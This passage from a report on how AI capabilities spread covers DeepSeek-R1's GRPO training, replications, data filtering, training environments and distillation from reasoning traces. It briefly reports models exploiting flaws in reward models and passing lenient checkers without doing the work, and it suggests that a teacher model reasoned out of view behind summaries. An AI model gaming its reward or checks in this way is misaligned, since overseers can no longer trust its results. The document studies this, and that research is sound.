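| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Scaffolding that searches for and revises solutions | Over 10 in coding | None | 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions | Over 22 in coding | 0.04% | Unchanged |
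| Human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

The figure of 3,900 comes from multiplying two gains. Fine-tuning on human examples raised people's ratings of the answers more than using 30 times the compute would have, and training on preferences then raised them more than a further 130-fold increase in compute would have. Davidson and colleagues consider the result too optimistic because OpenAI trained the model to improve these ratings. On the few ordinary language benchmarks where InstructGPT improved most, the 1.3-billion-weight version beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, which gives a gain of about 130.

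Several of the other estimates are probably too high as well. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning comes from Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. With enough text, the extra compute would have looked more useful and the method less so, and a check on other models gave much lower figures. For Minerva, a maths model, one way of extrapolating gave a gain of 1.2 million, which reflects the extrapolation method more than the model. Davidson and his co-authors also suspect that gains shrink when a developer combines several methods, though they had too little data to test this.

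Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10 times the pretraining compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on tests of graduate-level science and competition maths. Epoch's researchers attributed about half of the benefit to the reinforcement learning itself, since reasoning models still do better than their base models when the extended reasoning is turned off.

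*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay on claims of exponential progress, lists both human feedback and reinforcement learning on checkable problems among changes that are important but "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. That seems right for InstructGPT, because more pretraining would have been a very poor way to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions. The objection is weaker for maths and science questions, because larger pretrained models reliably do better on them.

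### DeepSeek's recipe for R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave the first detailed public account of how to train a model that matched o1. DeepSeek first trained R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning alone to V3's base model, which had only been pretrained.

At each step, R1-Zero attempted 32 problems in maths, coding, science or logic, and wrote 16 answers to each. A program gave an answer one reward for being correct and another for keeping its reasoning separate from its final answer. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the other 15, a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

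*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *A* is its advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, so that only correctness varies. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

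DeepSeek changed the weights to increase the average, over all the answers, of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*) − *βD*

The ratio *ρ* is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping keeps *ρ* within a range set by *ε*, which limits the gain from changing the model too much in one update. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek set *β* at 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

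The older standard method, PPO, scores answers with a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves a lot of memory. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with PPO's usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although it was not rewarded for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times more common as the model reviewed its work more often. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after step 8,000.

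It is less clear how much of this was new. DeepSeek's researchers say that V3's pretraining text contained a lot of maths and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce some good solutions, and reinforcement learning made them much more frequent.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make a usable product, DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained it in four stages. The table includes R1-Zero for comparison. The AlpacaEval test uses another model to rate how well the answers would please a user.

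| Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected answers | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, partly with reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The readable examples were R1-Zero outputs that people and V3 had rewritten. Training on them lowered the model's maths score by 19 points, which the next two stages recovered. DeepSeek used reward models for human preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit their flaws when trained on them for longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* adds that such rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the reasoning robust.

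R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and o1 scored 79.2%, by OpenAI's figures. o1 stayed ahead on graduate-level science questions, by 75.7% to 71.5%.

A follower could learn from DeepSeek's account of training R1 that it didn't need people to check each step of a model's reasoning. In research OpenAI published in 2023, people had checked 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning to train a model to judge solutions. DeepSeek used no such model for reasoning tasks and checked only the final answers. The account also gives settings that a follower would otherwise have to find by trial and error. For example, DeepSeek set the clip ratio *ε* to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, and warns that a lower value can weaken the training and a higher one can make it unstable.

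### From o1 to the first replications

DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in a February 2024 paper on language models for mathematics, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use a reasoning model. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, and it published charts showing that maths scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the full reasoning traces.

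Well-resourced followers needed little more than that. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. Alibaba released one on 28 November and Google on 19 December. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and paper, Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5, which it had trained in a broadly similar way. At least two companies had therefore found a working method without R1's paper.

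This speed was only partly due to o1-preview. DeepSeek had been working on reinforcement learning for maths since early 2024, and the other companies may also have had projects under way. The demonstration probably showed them how far the approach could go and that it deserved more compute, much as GPT-3 had done for scaling.

Small groups soon followed up on the paper. On 24 January, four days after R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero, for which they had trained a 3-billion-weight model to play a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations, check them and start again, and the researchers put the cost at under $30. A day later, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported large gains in maths for a 7-billion-weight model trained on only 8,000 problems. That month, Hugging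 Face, a company that hosts open models, started a public project to reconstruct R1's training data and code, which DeepSeek had not released.

These early replications reproduced the effect on a small scale and fell far short of R1's overall ability. In February, another Berkeley group reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly beat o1-preview on the AIME after about $4,500 of reinforcement learning. But the group started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers, so the $4,500 paid for only the last part of the improvement.

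News that the method worked reached a few large companies first. University groups took up the method within days of getting a full description. A company with thousands of GPUs could try several approaches until one worked, while a university group needed to know which one to try.

### Why these methods favour proliferation

RAND's report suggests that post-training and inference insights may deserve particular attention because they are relatively cheap and simple to apply, so small teams or individuals could use them to strengthen public models. The RAND researchers add that whether the spread of such methods is good or bad depends on what they improve. A technique that improves medical reasoning has different consequences from one that makes weapons easier to build, and many techniques would help with both.

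Suppose a capability takes 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train, as in the earlier example, and people have already downloaded the public weights of a model trained with a tenth of that. If someone then publishes a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on the relevant tasks, applying it would give the model that capability. If the method used the same share of training compute as InstructGPT, this would take about 9×10²¹ FLOP, so an actor with 10²² FLOP would have just enough compute. Without the method, the same actor would have waited years for ordinary algorithmic progress to bring the capability within reach.

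A developer may test a model carefully and find it harmless before releasing its weights, but later enhancements could make it more capable. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating test results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, testing with the best available enhancements, and leaving a safety buffer for enhancements that don't exist yet. Rules that apply only to very large training runs would miss nearly all post-training enhancements.

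Higher running costs will hardly deter someone who wants a few dangerous answers, because running a model is still extremely cheap compared with training one. Generating more answers per problem can also replace a lot of training. A version of DeepMind's AlphaCode with 300 million weights solved more coding problems with a million attempts at each than a version trained with about 100 times as much compute did with 1,000 attempts.

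The quality of the base model limits what these methods can do. GRPO learns nothing from a problem unless at least one answer in the group is correct. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, that chance falls to 15%, and most of the compute is wasted. Similarly, TinyZero's smallest model, with half a billion weights, just guessed and stopped. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, among models of the same size, those with more pretraining consistently did better after fine-tuning too. A published method therefore becomes more useful to small groups each time someone releases a stronger base model.

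### The rising cost of reinforcement learning

The main reason to expect these methods to spread is that they are cheap, though this is becoming less true of the best ones. DeepSeek did not disclose R1's cost until September 2025, eight months after the release. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, R1 took 41,000, and preparing the fine-tuning data took 5,000. At $2 an hour the total is $294,000, excluding V3 and earlier experiments on a smaller model.

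That is a small sum for a company, but 147,000 GPU-hours is about 5% of what V3 took, compared with 0.31% for InstructGPT. In the example above, a method that took 5% of the original training compute would need 1.5×10²³ FLOP, 15 times what the small actor has. Someone with eight of DeepSeek's GPUs would need two years to run that many GPU-hours, and couldn't fit V3's 671 billion weights in the GPUs' memory.

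Frontier developers have since gone much further. OpenAI's tenfold increase between o1 and o3 was an early step. According to a September 2025 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. Companies rarely publish exact figures, so post-training's current share of a frontier model's cost is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it is growing.

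The work has also become harder to organise. DeepSeek's system had to generate answers on one set of machines, check them with separate programs and update the model, while moving models in and out of memory between stages. Maths answers take moments to check, but software engineering tasks took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, so R1 improved little over V3 on those tasks. For writing and other tasks with no reliable check, DeepSeek relied on human-labelled examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

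Published reinforcement learning methods that keep working at large scale now benefit the largest developers most. A university group can still spend a few thousand dollars using such a method to improve a small model at one kind of task, but a developer with a large cluster can apply it to thousands of kinds of task and train for much longer.

### Safety research that also improves products

OpenAI's and DeepMind's early work on learning from human preferences came largely from people concerned with AI safety, who wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody could write down as a formula. The same method made language models much more pleasant to use, and critics have argued that this sped up the commercial race.

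Paul Christiano was the lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he still defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, though he rejected the idea that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment. He argued that RLHF had little effect on companies' revenue at the time, because imitating human examples worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could handle the obvious problems.

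A critic of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, commenting soon after ChatGPT's release, argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic said ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and guessed that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, mostly attributable to human feedback.

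The InstructGPT results support the critic on one point, that imitation was not nearly as good as training on preferences when people judged the answers. People preferred the model trained on preferences to the one trained only on examples, by a margin that would have taken over 130 times the compute to match. R1's final stage, which added preference rewards, raised its AlpacaEval score by 25 points but its AIME score by less than 2. Human feedback seems to improve a model's appeal much more than its reasoning, and ChatGPT affected the race mainly through its appeal.

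The $10 billion estimate is much weaker because the critic attributes most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback, when that success had several causes. OpenAI had used human feedback in InstructGPT ten months before ChatGPT without causing nearly as much excitement. ChatGPT also had a stronger base model and a chat interface, and it was free.

The effect of RLHF also depends on how soon someone else would have developed it. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* includes a reply arguing that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would probably have tried RLHF or something equally good, since he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. If companies had never adopted RLHF, the reply suggests, the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well. In either case, the safety researchers brought ChatGPT forward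 by less than the critic supposes, perhaps by months, though nobody has measured this.

Withholding the method would also have harmed safety. Developers use human feedback to train models both to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model for R1 on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. If OpenAI had kept the method secret, its competitors might have released models that were less useful and less safe. A paper probably could not have explained how to train models for safety without also explaining how to make them more useful.

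This complicates Bostrom's view that openness about safety techniques is easy to support. Whether a safety result speeds up racing depends on whether it makes a model more attractive to customers or cheaper to train, and on how long competitors would have taken to find it. Preference learning made models much more attractive to customers, but OpenAI's competitors had the skills to develop it themselves.

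Interpretability research, which studies what a network's internal calculations do, usually has a less direct route to products, but it can still help designers. In 2022, researchers developing H3, an alternative to attention, tested their designs on small tasks that drew on Anthropic's interpretability work. H3 didn't replace the transformer, so publishing that work seems to have done little harm. A finding that let developers train the same model with half the compute would do more harm, even if its discoverers had only been trying to understand the network.

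## Datasets and training environments

DeepSeek explained how it trained R1 but did not release the problems and examples it trained on, so outsiders trying to repeat the work had to assemble their own. Developers can spare others this effort by releasing data in several forms. A raw corpus is text gathered from the web with little selection. A filtered corpus is the part of it that someone judged worth training on, and a filtering recipe is the procedure for choosing that part. For reinforcement learning, a developer can release a training environment, which contains tasks for a model to attempt and a program that checks the results.

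### How filtering works

Most text corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Much of it is navigation menus, advertising, spam and copies of other pages. A fixed compute budget limits how many tokens a developer can train on, so spam takes the place of text the model might have learned from.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, measured how much data selection matters. They started with 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion documents and fixed the architecture and training settings at each model size, so that only the data differed between runs. They first re-extracted the text from the web pages' HTML, which raised scores by at least 2.5 points over Common Crawl's own extraction. They then used simple rules to remove spam and foreign-language pages, deleted duplicates, scored the remaining pages with a small classifier, and kept the highest-scoring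 ones.

Depending on the choice of classifier, models with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens scored from 35% to 44% on MMLU's exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. The best classifier was a simple one that looks at words and pairs of words, provided that the researchers carefully chose its examples of good and bad text. People's judgements of which pages were good were of limited use.

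The finished corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the raw pool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. The comparison with Llama is less informative because Meta trained its model well past 20 tokens per parameter to make it cheap to run.

Li and colleagues released the raw pool, the filtered corpus and the recipe together. The raw pool is 370 terabytes compressed. At the same rate of compression, the filtered corpus would be about 6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Someone who downloads it also does not have to repeat the 416 experiments that went into the baselines.

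Other developers rely on this work. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run on about 450 billion tokens from four public sources, including the DataComp-LM corpus. Its developers trusted the filtering that others had done, added three simple filters of their own and didn't remove pages that appeared in more than one source. Some recent releases are fully open. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open Swiss models, links to a list of all the training datasets, with their versions and licences, and anyone can download the datasets. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model released with its data mixtures, code and checkpoints from each stage of training.

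### Who gains from a filtered corpus

The actors in the earlier examples need very different amounts of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the actor with 10²² FLOP would train on about 180 billion tokens, less than 5% of the DataComp-LM corpus. The actor with 10²⁵ FLOP would need 5.8 trillion tokens, about one and a half times the corpus, and the one with 10²⁷ FLOP would need 58 trillion, or 15 times the corpus. The smallest actor can be very selective, while the largest has to reuse good pages many times or accept worse ones.

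Small-scale experiments show the advantage of selective filtering. *FLUX* (2026) compares ways of filtering the same web text by training 530-million-parameter models on 10.6 billion tokens each. Very light filtering kept 71% more text than the rules DataComp-LM borrowed from an earlier corpus, but the resulting model scored 2.6 points lower. The extra text couldn't have helped much, since both corpora contained more than the 10.6 billion tokens used to train each model.

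Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the opposite case, in which compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it and trained models of different sizes, repeating the text as many times as was useful. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered ones, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

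Mohri and colleagues predict that, for the full 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data would beat using a standard set of filters at around 10³⁰ FLOP. This is about 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest pretraining runs. The prediction extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and they tested only dense models without post-training. Still, the direction of the result makes sense, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from poor text without losing what it learned from good text.

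The advantage of strict filtering shrinks as compute grows, so it seems to be nearly the reverse of the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. A published corpus mostly has an access effect. The largest developers have less to gain from it because they have their own crawls and need far more text.

### Cheap data and data-driven progress

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that GPT-3's unprocessed dataset cost $660,000 to produce, with a 90% interval of $270,000 to $1.3 million. He estimated that an average project to build such a model spent about 31 times as much on compute as on data, with an interval of 7 to 97. Using his figure of $49 million for GPT-3's own compute, the ratio is about 74. He concluded that data was not a significant bottleneck. Missing datasets and data-processing code delayed EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model by perhaps four weeks,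 a small problem compared with its shortage of chips.

This is consistent with the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han found from newer data, about three times the gain from newer model recipes, because an input that is easy to obtain can still be responsible for much of the progress. Cottier asked what prevented other groups from building GPT-3, and text that anyone could collect is unlikely to have been the obstacle. Patel and Han asked how much better the text has become. Most of the later corpora they tested came from the same Common Crawl, so the improvement came largely from knowing which text to keep, and researchers published much of that knowledge.

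The size of the gain is also in dispute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues cite published estimates of up to a 3-fold gain from data selection, but they call these highly uncertain and leave them out of their main total. They point out that most older web corpora in the DataComp-LM study were within a factor of three of one another, although Li and colleagues claimed a 10-fold gain for their own corpus. The 3-fold and 12-fold estimates may be compatible, because Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction ends in 2023, before the DataComp-LM corpus existed, while Patel and Han's newest corpus dates from 2025.

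The 12-fold figure depends heavily on the test as well. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. Models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did worse on these than models trained on an older corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The Pile might have come out ahead on a test of programming or law. Both the 3-fold and 12-fold estimates also come from runs far below the frontier, where filtering probably helps most.

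Finding a good recipe takes little compute. Li and colleagues' smallest experiments took 26 GPU-hours each, about three hours on eight chips, and the results predicted fairly well which datasets would do best at 7 billion parameters. A university group could discover a filter on its own, whereas the scaling-law correction needed large runs. Publishing a filter probably saves followers months of work at most. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, adds that automated researchers could do this kind of trial and error well.

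Using text legally has become more expensive since Cottier's study. His $660,000 figure covers producing the dataset, but not a lawsuit. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, more than 2,000 times as much, to settle a case over pirated books. Costs like these fall mainly on companies that are visible and rich enough to be worth suing. They make legal data a larger barrier for a respectable start-up, but they would hardly stop an anonymous group that downloads the same books.

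### Small sets of examples

A small dataset can have a large effect. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released s1, which they made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a public model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. They started with 59,000 questions, removed badly formatted ones and those that two existing models could already answer, and then sampled from 50 subjects, favoring questions with long solutions.

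Training on the 1,000 selected examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored about 45%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave only 53%, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 37%.

These percentages come from only 30 questions, so careful selection produced four more correct answers than random selection, a difference that could be partly luck. The $14 also leaves out nearly all the work behind the result. Alibaba had paid to pretrain the base model, and one of Google's models generated the worked reasoning. The 1,000 examples probably taught Qwen to apply its existing abilities for longer and more carefully.

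A dataset this small spreads about as easily as an idea because it fits in an email. To use it, the recipient needs only a downloaded base model and a few hours of rented chips. Frontier developers gain little from it because they already have stronger reasoning models and can write or generate their own examples.

### What a training environment contains

Reinforcement learning needs tasks, and a useful task includes an environment for the model to work in. For a programming task, the environment might contain a copy of a real project from just before its developers fixed a bug, with all the software needed to run it. The model reads the files, edits the code and runs it. A checking program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen and gives a reward if they pass. Other environments imitate websites or office software. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply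 chain of companies that build environments for tasks such as navigating a web browser and making financial models in Excel.

The checking program is often the hardest part of an environment to build. If it is too lenient, the model learns to pass the test without doing the work, and if it is too strict, the model gets no reward for correct solutions. The tasks must also be ones the model solves only some of the time, so an environment loses its value to a frontier developer as the developer's models improve. It may then suit a follower's weaker models, so the leader can lose little by releasing it and still save the follower a lot of work.

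AI laboratories reportedly pay a good deal for new training environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. People in the industry told Epoch AI, for a January 2026 explainer, that single tasks mostly sold for $200 to $2,000. These figures are second-hand, and one buyer's prices may not be typical.

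Many training environments are free. By the start of 2026, anyone could download SWE-smith, which has 50,000 programming tasks that researchers generated by inserting bugs into 128 public projects. The company Prime Intellect ran a hub where people shared environments, and Nvidia had released a collection with its open models. Public environments cover maths and code, where answers are easy to check, more than the office work that companies are now buying environments for.

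In a July 2025 project, Together AI and Agentica, a group that began at Berkeley, trained the public model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 programming tasks from a free collection called R2E-Gym. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 23% to 42%. Training took six days on 64 H100s, which would cost about $18,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Buying the tasks at the prices above would have cost between $900,000 and $9 million, so the free environments may have saved the project far more than it spent on compute. However, the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks, so the gain may not carry over to other work.

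How much a rival gains from released environments depends on what makes them valuable. MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, an investor newsletter, reports Greenblatt's argument that environments have improved in the last two years mostly because laboratories learned what to build. The newsletter's author had been more inclined to credit data from human experts. If Greenblatt is right, a few well-made examples could be nearly as useful to a rival as the whole collection, because the rival's engineers could copy the design. But if the value comes mainly from expert knowledge, rivals gain only from the tasks they receive, since each further task has to be bought or written separately.

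The second possibility would also make data a tighter constraint on progress overall. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow very rapid progress but not stop it.

### Whether transparency helps rivals

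Developers have become less willing to describe their training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Of the 27 releases that made the weights public but little else, 23 stated the size of the corpus, only five adequately explained how it was acquired, and none gave its full composition by subject. Between successive releases in the same family, disclosure fell in 11 cases and rose in six. The criteria are strict, and a report can contain useful information without meeting them.

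Competition is only one reason for this. EleutherAI's *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* lists the threat of copyright lawsuits as another commonly cited reason. EleutherAI released its own dataset, The Pile, in 2020. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* describes how it became a standard resource for developers, then a liability because it included Books3, a collection of pirated books.

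The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers report the size of their text data in broad bands, the highest being anything over 10 trillion tokens. They also name the large public datasets they used and, for scraped text, list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content (small companies can list fewer). They don't have to disclose their filter settings or the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

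A rival would learn little from this list of sources. It can crawl the same websites, and knowing that a competitor used Wikipedia or a newspaper doesn't tell it which pages the competitor kept after filtering. It might occasionally find a source it had overlooked. xAI nonetheless sued in December 2025 to block a similar California law, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets.

More detail can be useful to followers. Meta's report on the first Llama model, in February 2023, listed the sources of its training text and the share from each. Within two months, the company Together and its partners had used that description to build RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus with 1.2 trillion tokens. As Islam and Zaman note, Meta's later reports have no equivalent breakdown. But even this detail didn't give the imitators what mattered most, which was a better way to filter the data. When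 Li and colleagues compared existing corpora, RedPajama did worse than RefinedWeb, which contains only well-filtered web pages.

Copyright holders and auditors mostly want facts that would be of little help in training a model. Authors want to know whether a particular book is in the corpus, and auditors want to know whether test questions are, because a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is. None of the 41 releases met the criterion for reporting overlap between test and training data. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* argues that developers can provide meaningful information without releasing whole datasets. A search tool that reports whether a text is present would give authors what they need and reveal almost nothing to rivals about filtering. A developer's main reason to refuse would then be the risk of being sued.

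### Controlled access to datasets

Cottier proposed that developers stop releasing large new datasets and consider "structured access" instead, where the owner lets outsiders train models on the data without giving them a copy. He presented this as preparation for a time when data might be more valuable, and said that further thought could easily change his mind.

Restricting access to web text probably comes too late, because good corpora are already public and anyone can apply the published filters to newer pages from Common Crawl. Withdrawing a corpus also has limited effect. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) found that the copy of The Pile available to its researchers no longer contained Books3 and four other parts, but people who downloaded the original can still use it. Letting customers train on a corpus without copying it would be awkward at this scale, because the owner would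 have to either run the training on its own cluster or send trillions of tokens to a customer who could save them.

Putting open corpora behind structured access would reduce outside scrutiny of the data and hurt the people who gain most from it, such as university groups and those who study how training data affects a model. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends structured access for a different purpose, to add scrutiny by letting outside researchers examine models and data that companies keep closed.

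Cottier's idea suits training environments better. An owner can keep an environment on its own servers, send each task to the customer's model and return only the results and a score. The customer could record the tasks and its model's successful attempts, but would have to write its own checking programs to reuse them. The owner could also refuse customers or cut them off, which would matter most for tasks that train dangerous skills, such as hacking.

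## Model answers and reasoning traces used as training data

Even if a developer publishes no papers and keeps its weights, code and training data secret, it has to show its model's answers to the customers who buy access, and a competitor can train its own model on those answers. In this process, called distillation, the model that writes the answers is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student.

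### How distillation works

Google researchers described the original technique in 2015. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability. The student learns to reproduce all of these probabilities by minimising

−Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x*, *q*(*x*) is the student's, and the sum covers every token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%. The student learns the right answer, and also that Sydney is the likeliest wrong one.

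Customers of a commercial model don't see enough of these probabilities to do this. People now use "distillation" for a simpler method, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A developer collects text the teacher generated and trains the student to predict it, which in the example means minimising −ln *q*("Canberra").

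The developer starts with prompts that require the skill it wants the student model to learn. It sends them to the teacher model, discards the wrong or badly written answers, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Most developers then train the student further with reinforcement learning. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that these datasets usually contain around a million prompts and that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part.

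Model answers are cheap to buy. DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that these examples total around 4 billion tokens. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000. The same amount from Kimi K3 would cost $60,000. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on this text for one pass takes about 6 × 32×10⁹ × 4×10⁹ = 7.7×10²⁰ FLOP, so the actor with 10²² FLOP in the earlier examples has enough compute for a dozen passes.

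Developers routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way, according to Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) adds that academics often distil commercial models too, and that most people consider this legitimate if the result doesn't compete with the original. The dispute is about companies that distil a rival's model to build a competing product, which the American developers' terms of service forbid.

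### Why traces teach more than answers

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares training small student models on a teacher model's full reasoning traces, on versions rewritten to be less instructive, and on its final answers alone. The table gives the students' percentage accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

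| Student and test | Full traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |

A student model trained only on a problem's final answer, such as 18, has one or two tokens to learn from, and they don't show how the teacher model reached it. A reasoning trace has hundreds of tokens, and each step may be simple enough for a small model to imitate.

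The gap probably exaggerates the value of traces. A student trained on bare answers also loses the habit of reasoning before it answers, which may explain part of its low score. Even if the traces were hidden, a rival could let the student write its own reasoning and reward it when its answer matches the teacher's.

Reasoning traces also matter less when the answer consists of visible steps. A model that operates a website has to click and type, and the customer can record those actions. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's actions and reasoning succeeded at 41.5% of tasks on imitation websites, compared with 33.6% for a student trained on the actions alone. Another student, whose teacher was Gemini 3 Pro with a larger thinking budget, succeeded at only 24.4%. The researchers suspect that this teacher did more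 of its reasoning out of view and wrote down only a summary. If they are right, a summary can be worse training material than no reasoning, although one run is weak evidence.

OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since o1, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Google initially showed Gemini's traces but soon stopped, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. The experiments suggest that hiding traces protects maths skills better than coding or tool-use skills, because much of the latter is visible in the model's actions.

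### DeepSeek's test on small models

*DeepSeek-R1* directly compares distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on the examples from R1. It also distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
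| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

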